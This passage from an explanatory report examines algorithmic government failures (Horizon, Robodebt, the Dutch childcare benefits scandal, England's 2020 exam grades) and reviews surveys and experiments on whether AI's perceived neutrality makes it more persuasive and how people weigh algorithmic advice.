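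In February 2026, a cross-party group in the House of Lords proposed bringing back the section 69 test, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The test would not necessarily have prevented wrongful convictions. In the same debate, Lord Beamish described a postmistress in Northumberland who had just received a letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. Other convictions from the 1990s relied on an earlier accounting program called Capture. Section 69 was easy to satisfy in practice. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the country's highest court accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working.

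By March 2026 the same peers had a narrower proposal. Courts could still admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would have to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, read out a letter in which the minister acknowledged that France, Germany and India have stricter rules. He said their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". But the minister apparently preferred changing court rules to changing the law, and the peers withdrew their amendment.

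The main argument for the presumption is practical, because prosecutors use computer output in huge numbers of routine cases, including driving offences. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to establish in every case that the computer worked. The peers' March proposal would largely avoid that problem by requiring proof only where there was a reasonable challenge. The committee approved draft changes to the rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers. However, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on 5 October, contain nothing on the subject and leave the presumption in place.

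### Robodebt

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. In 2016 the welfare agency Centrelink fully launched a system, later known as Robodebt, that compared the earnings claimants had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the claimant did not supply payslips or bank statements, the system spread the tax office figure evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year, and used the result to calculate how much benefit the person should have received.

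A casual worker, for example, might stay on an employer's books all year but have shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. She earns A$2,000 in each of those fortnights and claims no benefit. In each of the other 13, she earns nothing, truthfully reports this, and receives the full benefit of A$550. In this simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

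| Per fortnight | Without work | With work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$550 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$550 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$40 | Not claimed |

At the averaged figure, her benefit falls by 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510. The system would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by that amount 13 times, and would issue a demand for A$6,630. She owes nothing. The tax office's figure and the division are both correct, but an annual average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and people who move in and out of work are among the least likely to have them.

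Centrelink staff had sometimes used averaging before, but they had usually tried to get the real figures from employers first. The new system passed that job to claimants, who might need payslips from years earlier. The number of reviews started rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

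Complaints filled the news within months of the launch, and claimants set up a website, Not My Debt, to collect their stories. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an averaged figure did not prove a debt. The government could have appealed, which might have led to a ruling that applied to everyone, but it accepted the loss in individual cases and continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so most other claimants never heard about them. The government conceded in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that a claimant named Deanna Amato brought with the help of a legal aid office. The royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging was unlawful.

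### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a risk model to help decide which applications its staff should check. The model learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and one factor it used was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that officials who received a high-risk application got no information about why the model had selected it.

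The model only selected people for checks, and much of the harm came from how the authority then treated them. Parents had to document all their childcare costs and show that they had paid their own share. If a parent could not account for a few hundred euros, the authority could demand the whole year's allowance back, often more than €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years. The authority also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

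In 2014 the authority stopped the allowances of several hundred families who used the same childminding agency. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed the pattern because many of them came to her. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the families in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament uncovered the wider scandal over the next two years. The Council of State changed its position in October 2019. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

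It is unclear how much of this the risk model caused. Officials also used tip-offs and pursued all the customers of childcare agencies they suspected, and the same repayment rule could have ruined families without an algorithm. The model sent some groups of parents into this merciless system more often than others, without giving officials a reason they could examine.

### England's 2020 exam grades

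When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. Teachers' estimates tend to be generous, so Ofqual mostly ignored them for larger classes. It took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for the current pupils' earlier exam scores, and gave out the resulting grades following the teachers' rankings.

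Suppose a class has 20 pupils and, after the adjustment, the school's record implies 10% A grades, 40% B and 50% C. The top two pupils get an A, the next eight a B and the rest a C, whatever they could have done in an exam. If the record implied no grade above a B, even a brilliant pupil could get no higher than a B. For very small classes Ofqual used the teachers' grades, because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of pupils will do. Private schools have more small classes, so they benefited from this more often.

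Ofqual released the A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39% of the grades, some 280,000, were lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils could appeal only through their school and could not dispute the ranking. They protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government let them keep the teacher's grade if it was higher. The reversal replaced one kind of error with another, because the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter the year before to 38%, far too large an increase to reflect a real improvement.

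### Why did the exam algorithm fall so quickly?

| System | In use from | Decisive reversal | Time taken | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grading | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days | About 280,000 lowered grades |
| Robodebt | 2016 | November 2019 | About 3 years | About 433,000 people |
| Dutch risk model | 2013 | January 2021 | About 7 years | More than 40,000 parents |
| Horizon | 1999 | December 2019 | About 20 years | More than 900 convicted |

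One explanation is that people can contest harm more easily when it happens publicly to many of them at once and they already belong to organised groups. The exam results fit this well. Pupils received their grades on the same morning, could compare them with their classmates', and had parents, head teachers and teaching unions on their side. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages that day, so nobody had to uncover a hidden fault. Statisticians and a parliamentary committee had raised concerns about the method earlier in the year, but the government abandoned it only after pupils had received their grades.

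Horizon's own history also supports the explanation, and it is better evidence than a comparison between countries because the software and the organisation defending it stayed largely the same while the victims' situation changed. For the first decade the victims were isolated, and little happened. Once they had found each other, they could share the cost of a lawsuit, though their campaign group still needed ten years to win in court. After millions of people had watched the drama, Parliament acted in less than five months. Subpostmasters had had an organisation all along, the National Federation of SubPostmasters, but it depended on Post Office funding and defended Horizon.

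Robodebt fits less well, because it was a national controversy involving hundreds of thousands of people by early 2017 and still lasted almost three more years. Its victims received their letters at different times and were claiming benefits, which made it easy for politicians to portray them as cheats. But the government also had strong reasons to continue. It had counted on saving more than A$1 billion, and it could end awkward cases by cancelling individual debts, whereas a government could not quietly settle with an entire year group of pupils.

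How much an institution stood to lose by backing down may have mattered as much as how visible the harm was. Ofqual already had a complete set of teachers' grades to use instead, universities needed an answer within days, and Scotland had dropped a similar method the week before. For the Post Office, admitting that Horizon was unreliable meant reopening hundreds of convictions and paying compensation on a scale that threatened its finances. Four cases are too few to separate these influences, and in all four the error eventually came out. Visibility probably matters most at the beginning, when each victim has to work out whether the system is wrong or they made a mistake. After that, an institution with enough to lose can refuse to admit the error for years.

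### Faith in the machine or self-interest?

Managers in three of the four cases kept defending their systems after people inside or close to their organisations warned them. The Post Office had Clarke's advice in 2013, and the Australian government had its lawyers' advice in 2014. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards the families from the childminding agency and should compensate them. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon. He added that it was now opposing the first Capture appeal, apparently still arguing "that the computer cannot be wrong". Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (June 2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear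 case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

Automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, does not explain all of this. Managers had budgets and reputations to protect, and might have defended a mistaken accountant just as stubbornly. Belief in the machine explains more about the behaviour of people with nothing to gain, such as the judge who ruled against Castleton and the jurors who convicted subpostmasters. The Post Office could get its way because they found its computer records more believable than a subpostmaster's word. But jurors heard about those records from an expert witness and a respected national institution, so they were not trusting the software alone. Experiments, unlike scandals, can separate these influences.

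The systems were also much simpler than current AI. Horizon kept accounts, Robodebt relied on division, and Ofqual used a statistical formula. Only the Dutch model learned from data, and none of them could argue for its conclusions in ordinary language. Their errors could usually be exposed by checking a fact, such as the amount of cash in the till or the pay recorded on a payslip. There is no comparable fact to check when a language model recommends one hospital site over another. But people who use language models see them make mistakes, and courts may be less inclined to presume that they work. In the March debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron said that keeping the presumption in an age of AI hallucinations and deepfakes "creates distrust in the law".

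In its call for evidence, the Ministry of Justice proposed that any reform should cover AI-generated evidence but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Until ministers or Parliament change the rule, a prosecutor who offers an AI system's output to an English court can, in principle, rely on the same presumption that helped the Post Office.

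## Does a reputation for neutrality make AI more persuasive?

Nobody can tell from the Post Office trials how much the computer's reputation swayed the jurors, but researchers can measure this kind of influence by attributing identical messages to different sources. Their results suggest that a neutral image sometimes helps an AI persuade people but accounts for only part of its influence. In the most direct test, warning people that ChatGPT favoured the other political party reduced its effect on their beliefs by about a quarter. Surveys also suggest that AI's reputation is weaker than headlines comparing it with politicians imply.

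### The machine heuristic

People rarely investigate a source before deciding whether to believe it. They use shortcuts, such as believing a doctor because doctors usually know about medicine. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described a similar shortcut, the machine heuristic, by which people assume that a machine's output is accurate and unbiased. A resident of South might accept the hospital system's answer without checking it, reasoning that the system is good at arithmetic and has no personal ties to North.

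This reasoning assumes that a machine is competent and has no ulterior motive. Both assumptions are safe for a pocket calculator, but for a language model the second leaves out the interests of its developers and of the council that writes its instructions.

Drawing on work by Sundar and others, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) argue in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that people also expect a machine to be impersonal, cold and calculating, even when its words could have come from a human. People accept these traits in technical work, where they want objectivity, but may find them out of place in a political conversation. If so, the heuristic should help an AI most when people see the question as technical, as they might if the council presented its choice of hospital site as a matter of travel times.

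### Do people trust AI more than politicians?

In September 2026 the polling company Ipsos (2026) published its latest survey of how trustworthy people in 31 countries consider various professions, which included AI chatbots for the first time. According to Ipsos' *Médecins, politiques, IA* (2026), 15% of French respondents considered AI agents trustworthy, compared with 8% for politicians and 70% for doctors. Chauvin's *Un sondage l'affirme* (2026) presented AI's lead over politicians as a symbolic turning point and suggested that some users find AI reassuringly neutral. But Ipsos did not ask about neutrality, and its own summary listed AI agents with politicians and influencers as groups the public rejects.

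These percentages mean that at most 15% of French people could be turning from politicians to AI. That is the share who trust AI but not politicians if nobody trusts both. If everyone who trusts politicians also trusts AI, the share is only 7%. Across the 31 countries, AI outranked politicians even though few respondents trusted it. Only 23% found chatbots trustworthy and 40% found them untrustworthy, while politicians came last, with 13% finding them trustworthy.

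Trust is also low when pollsters ask specifically about politics. Ifop's *Presidentielle 2027* (2026) asked 1,000 French adults in July how far they trusted "information on political subjects produced by an artificial intelligence", and 81% did not trust it, including 39% who did not trust it at all. If an AI recommended the presidential candidate who best matched their opinions, only 3% said they would probably follow the recommendation, though this rose to 11% among those aged 18 to 24. Another 29% would consider it along with other information, and 68% would ignore it completely.

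Yet in a December 2025 survey for Ipsos' *IA et politique* (2026), 25% of French adults said they had already asked an AI model about a politician or party. Ipsos also asked what people would want to know first if they did, and 30% chose which candidate or party was closest to their own ideas. A voter can ask for such a match without feeling bound by it, so this result is compatible with Ifop's 3%. But people are poor judges of what influences them, so surveys are better evidence of AI's reputation than of its influence. Someone who intends to ignore a recommendation may still remember it when voting.

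The most favourable results come from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that consults people around the world about AI. In CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which covers rounds of about 1,000 participants each between March and August 2025, people said that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Participants trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their chatbots.

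CIP asked how far people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and this wording may explain part of the difference from Ipsos. It brings to mind a personal assistant that tries to help its user. A system that chooses between North and South cannot serve both districts' interests in this way. CIP's participants may also have been more familiar with AI than the general public.

### The chatbot, the company and the government

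CIP found that people trusted AI chatbots but not the companies that make them. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which people also distrusted the executives promoting the technology. In the United States, Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks the AI industry among the least trusted industries the polling company tracks.

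This pattern does not hold everywhere. Across 31 countries, Ipsos found that an average of 31% of people considered technology entrepreneurs trustworthy and 25% did not, a better result than for chatbots. In the United States, only 22% trusted these entrepreneurs and 38% did not. Trust in chatbots shows a similar geographical divide. The nine countries where a majority considered them untrustworthy are all European or English-speaking. Morning Consult reports average net trust (the share of people who trust minus the share who distrust) of about 50 points in Africa, South America and Asia. Most experiments on AI and political persuasion come from the United States and Britain, so their results may not apply in the countries where people trust AI most.

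People may view a government's use of AI differently again. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that more than four in ten people across 33 countries think AI could help governments improve services or cut costs. Fewer are confident that governments will provide safeguards such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reviews actual government uses of AI and identifies public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of them.

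If the city bought a commercial model to choose its hospital site, residents might judge it by their opinion of the chatbot on their phones, the company's owner or the council. A resident can ignore her own chatbot or switch to another, but she can't do either with the council's. High trust in personal chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people would accept an official one.

General trust in automation is also a poor predictor of who would treat AI as an authority. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, the Italian survey of 610 people discussed earlier, Milella and Cabitza asked about situations ranging from choosing a driving route to judging a criminal case. They use "algority" for the tendency to treat an algorithm as an authority where others would turn to a human expert. Respondents who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to follow a navigation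 system over a friend's suggested route, with a correlation of 0.16. The correlation was about as weak for criminal judgment, even though a wrongful conviction does far more harm than a bad route.

The researchers also measured how much moral weight people gave to respect for authority. People who gave it more weight were slightly less inclined to prefer an AI's judgment in a criminal case. The correlation was weak (−0.11, or about 1% of the variation), but its direction is evidence against the idea that people simply transfer a general habit of obedience to machines.

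### Hearing the other side from a machine

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments, with more than 2,000 participants in total, that tested whether people listen more openly to an AI. Within each experiment, everyone read the same message, which contradicted their own view on a divisive issue. The researchers told some participants that the message came from an AI and others that it came from a person or group.

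In two of the experiments the message was about universal healthcare, and the supposed author was either ChatGPT or a human. The human was another participant in one experiment and an expert on the subject in the other. People rated the source as follows, with higher numbers meaning more of the quality:

| Perceived quality | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
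| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intent to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

People rated ChatGPT 0.86 points more informative than another participant, which was its largest advantage in that comparison. They rated it only 0.53 points more informative than the expert, but the gap in perceived intent to persuade grew to 1.28 points. People apparently suspected that the expert wanted to win them over. This is some of the best evidence that AI has a reputation for lacking motives as well as for knowing a lot.

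In the other two experiments, the human sources were a social media influencer writing about vaccination and an advocacy group writing about gun control. People said they were more receptive to the opposing view, and more willing to share it, when it came from an AI. After the gun-control message, those who thought an AI had written it also felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side, rating them 40.5 rather than 36.0 on a "feeling thermometer". Lu and colleagues also found evidence that AI messages changed attitudes, but they describe it as preliminary.

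Comparing AI with an influencer or an advocacy group is an easy test, because people expect both to have an agenda. The comparison with an expert was harder, but its published results cover only how people saw the source, not whether they became more receptive. One experiment attributed its message to Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024, so part of the evidence also predates much of the partisan argument about AI bias.

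### A label that made no difference

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of opinion directly. In July 2024, the researchers asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or allowing the import of prescription drugs. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third nothing about the author.

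The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference, even though most participants believed them. Support rose 1.04 points less among people who thought an AI had written the message than among those who thought a human expert had. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more.

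That range allows for a modest penalty for AI authorship, but any advantage the machine heuristic gave AI over a human expert was probably smaller than a tenth of the message's total effect. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed the label, the estimated penalty grew to 1.82 points and was nearly statistically significant. Older participants responded significantly less to the AI label than to the human one.

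The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages would be likely to persuade. Readers therefore had little reason to feel threatened or to ask what the author wanted. The messages also relied on evidence and expert endorsements, which may persuade people regardless of who they think wrote the message. An AI's apparent lack of motive could matter more when a message challenges a belief that people care about.

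### When ChatGPT seems to favour the other party

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) is the clearest test of whether perceived neutrality makes AI more persuasive. The researchers randomly varied what people read about ChatGPT's politics before it tried to talk them out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject. The experiment ran in the United States from 17 December 2025 to 4 January 2026, with 2,144 participants.

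The researchers chose six such beliefs that did not all suit one party. Among them were the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. Participants picked one of two opposing statements and rated how strongly they agreed with it from 0 to 4. Anyone who agreed at least moderately with a mistaken statement could discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for three exchanges. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

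Before the conversation, each participant had an equal chance of being in one of four groups:

- One group saw only a waiting screen.
- Another read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct them, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans read about mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, while Democrats read about cable news, the social network X and conservative websites.
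- The last group read the same partisan warning plus details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned of his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats learned of his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

The details about Altman and the photographs were real, so a critic from either party could have used such facts about its maker to argue against ChatGPT. After the conversation, participants answered the original question again. Anyone who switched to the economists' statement counted as having zero agreement with the mistaken statement.

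| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | – |
| Warning of partisan training data | 0.93 points | 23% |
| Same warning plus Altman's politics | 0.86 points | 28% |

The confidence interval for the 28% reduction runs from 16% to 40%. The strong warning also made complete changes of mind less common. With no warning, 34.4% of participants stopped agreeing with the mistaken statement or adopted the economists' view, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning.

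People who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and had seen a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician they probably disliked, still changed their views 72% as much as people who had read nothing. Adding the details about Altman to the warning about training data made little difference, but the experiment did not test those details alone.

The share of the conversation's effect that survived the warning may be somewhat overstated. Participants qualified by agreeing with a mistaken statement shortly before, and strong answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a question again. Part of the 1.20-point fall might therefore have happened without any conversation, but every group talked to ChatGPT, so there is no comparison group to show how much. If 0.20 points came from drift, the strong warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00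 point, or 34%. The drift would have to reach 0.52 points for the warning to have removed half of the conversation's real effect. About a fifth of participants also failed to recall correctly whether they had read about a bias, or which one, so the warning may have had a larger effect on attentive readers.

The general warning had no measurable effect. Porter's cost-benefit analysts lost credibility when critics exposed their use of judgment, but warning participants that AI may be biased did ChatGPT no comparable harm. Participants seem to have minded a bias against their own side much more than the possibility of bias in general. This result suggests that the similar disclaimers many chatbots display do little to make people more sceptical of an argument.

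Transcripts of the conversations help explain how the partisan warnings worked. The researchers found little sign that participants used the warning as an excuse to ignore the arguments. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and less supportive of politicians using it to gather information about policy.

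Among people who received no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them. The warnings increased this belief in both parties. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the loss of persuasion did not differ significantly by party, strength of party identification, or prior trust in AI. Either party could apparently weaken ChatGPT's influence over its own supporters by convincing them that it is biased toward the other party, regardless of the measured political slant of its answers.

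### Objections to AI campaigners

An organisation that uses AI to persuade people also risks annoying them. In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact them through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The campaign's stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade them.

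People rated contact by AI as less acceptable than contact by a human, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and said they would be more inclined to avoid future campaigns. But they were just as willing to take part in the conversation. In Britain, people who usually avoid talking about politics responded relatively well to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward.

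In the United States, open persuasion raised the perceived threat to people's freedom by 0.87 points, while the use of AI raised it by 0.19. People were apparently more worried by a campaign's intentions than by its technology. Participants only imagined talking to the chatbot. Still, the results suggest that people who disapprove of AI campaigning may talk to AI campaigners anyway, and that some of the backlash could fall on whoever deployed them.

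### How can all these results be true?

The experiments measured different things. Lu and colleagues found that people can consider a source less biased than a human expert without being more persuaded by it. People can also object to a campaign's use of AI and still find its arguments convincing. Ifop found that 81% distrust political information from AI, but AI could still persuade them, because people can accept a good argument from a source they don't trust.

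The human rival also matters. AI did well against influencers and advocacy groups, whose motives people suspect, but Gallegos and colleagues found no advantage over a policy expert. The surveys show a similar pattern, with chatbots outranking politicians but falling far behind doctors. A neutral image therefore probably helps AI most where people expect the human alternative to have an agenda, as residents of South might expect of a council with a record of favouritism.

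An AI can also seem to have a motive when people connect it to someone who has one. The AI sources used by Lu and colleagues had no declared connection to either side of the debate. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's chatbot worked for a campaign that disagreed with the participant, and DiGiuseppe and Robison linked ChatGPT to the opposing party. Researchers could test the effect of these connections by attributing an identical message to an independent AI, a party's AI and the party itself. If the party's AI were no more persuasive than the party, that would suggest people's trust in machines depends on who they think is behind them.

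Together, these results suggest that people trust an AI somewhat more because they think it has no side, that this trust matters most on divisive questions, and that a few sentences can take much of it away. No single experiment has varied all of these conditions, so differences between their results could also come from the topics, the models or the dates. For example, partisan disputes about AI were much more prominent by the end of 2025 than when people still used Bard.

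### Persuasion in one sitting and lasting authority

In Arendt's terms, most of this evidence concerns persuasion rather than authority. Every message in the persuasion experiments contained arguments, and participants may have changed their minds because they found those arguments good. The 72% of ChatGPT's effect that remained after the strong warning fits this explanation, since Sam Altman's donation to a politician does not weaken an argument about tax revenue. But some of that 72% could reflect deference, because people may think an AI knows a lot about economics even if they also think it is biased.

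To test for deference, researchers would have to give people the AI's conclusion without its reasons and compare its effect with that of the same conclusion from a human. Experiments on advice-taking often do something close to this. Researchers would also need to study repeated use. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured opinions immediately after one short conversation, but a person who consults a chatbot every day for years might come to rely on it or learn to notice its mistakes.

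The participants in these experiments also didn't have to accept a decision that went against them. A participant who changed her mind about rent control lost nothing, but a resident of South who accepts the hospital system's answer gives up a hospital. The council's critics would have a strong incentive to tell her that the system favours North. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants tended to argue back after this kind of warning, even though they had much less at stake.

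The researchers also did not test the opposite message, that ChatGPT favours the participant's own party. This might make an AI more persuasive to that party's supporters. If so, rival parties could each promote a system that their own voters trust, and each system might become highly influential but be unable to settle disputes between the parties.

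## Do citizens and officials defer to algorithmic advice?

Experiments on advice-taking usually give people advice without the arguments for it. They suggest that people often give an algorithm a little more weight than a comparable human adviser, but that most stay closer to their own opinion than to the advice of either. Evidence from government offices is more mixed. Some judges and child-protection workers regularly depart from risk scores, while clerks in Polish job centres almost never changed the computer's result. The clerks may have accepted it for reasons that had little to do with the computer's reputation for objectivity.

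### Measuring how far people follow advice

Suppose a planner guesses that a hospital in North would treat 40 emergencies a day. The city's AI system forecasts 60, and the planner settles on 50. Psychologists describe such a change with a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The planner's weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

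Giving advice a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway towards it, may be sensible. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, explain that a person who hears one randomly chosen stranger's estimate should generally average it with their own. In practice, people move only 30–35% of the way towards the other estimate. Deference in Lange's sense, where the AI's output replaces a person's own reasons, would mean a weight close to 1. A group's average can hide this deference, because it is 0.5 both when everyone moves halfway and when half the group ignores the advice and the other half adopts it outright.

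The measure also works only with numerical estimates. When people choose between options, such as North and South, researchers instead count how many pick the one the adviser recommended.

### Aversion after errors, appreciation before them

Two papers with apparently opposite conclusions framed the debate. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play a business school's admissions officer and predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some the results of their own, some both, and some neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay.

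The model predicted the students' results clearly better than the participants did. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual results, compared with 0.16 for theirs. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to bet on it, even when they had just seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. They also found it when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so vanity can't fully explain it.

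Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone another estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Half were told that this estimate came from an algorithm, and half that it came from people in an earlier study. Participants moved their guesses further toward the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and the same pattern held for two less mathematical tasks.

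| Task | Weight given to "algorithm" | Weight given to "other people" |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| One person's attraction to another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, they expected people to prefer human advice.

The two papers are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had seen no forecasts also either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. People seem to start out with a fairly favourable view of an algorithm and to lose confidence quickly once they see it make mistakes.

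Errors in political decisions are often invisible. A city that builds its hospital in the north never finds out how many lives a hospital in the south would have saved. Logg and colleagues make a similar point about hiring and dating, where choosing one person prevents anyone from seeing how another choice would have gone. An AI system that advises on such decisions could therefore keep people's initial trust for years. But people who catch a chatbot making mistakes every week may also distrust an official system whose mistakes they cannot see.

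"Appreciation" is also too strong a word for what Logg and colleagues found. In a further experiment, they told some participants that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 people, and others that the advice came from one person. An average of 314 guesses is so much more reliable than a single guess that people should have relied on it almost entirely, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34, compared with 0.24 for one person's advice. When money depended on the choice, 88% of people preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

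Professional experience reduced people's use of advice further. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government or its contractors. The questions included whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Members of the public gave more weight to an algorithm than to human forecasters, while the professionals heavily discounted both. As a result, the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, so it is weak evidence that experts generally make worse forecasts by relying on their own judgment.

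### On which side do political questions fall?

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to reconcile such findings by combining 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It tests whether people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Coders rated each situation on both points, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works.

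People preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50). The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual responses. If responses follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.27 means that about 61% of responses to the AI are more favourable than the average response to a human, while a *d* of −0.50 means that only about 31% are.

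MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports a meta-analysis which found that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Political decisions often contain both kinds of task. A decision about where to cut ambulance services, for example, may involve forecasting emergency admissions, weighing distance against medical need, and hearing residents' appeals. Forecasting looks impersonal, and people may well think a machine does it better. They have less reason to think so about weighing distance against need, and a resident who appeals wants somebody to consider her circumstances. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that people would favour AI for the forecast and resist it for the other two tasks.

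Whether a task seems personal can also depend on who is judging it. A tax office sees picking out suspicious childcare claims as sorting data, but it is personal to a parent whose allowance has stopped.

Calling a decision technical may not be enough to make people prefer AI. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports additional analyses in which coders rated how much each task depended on logical reasoning. For highly analytical tasks that needed little personal treatment, people still slightly preferred humans (*d* = −0.20). People apparently have to believe that AI is better at the particular task, and its reputation for logic does not guarantee that they will.

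The results also vary considerably, according to the supplement. With outliers removed, the true effect in four out of five new studies would be expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, even when both conditions held. So a new study could find mild aversion where the theory predicts appreciation. The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and only a few concern government.

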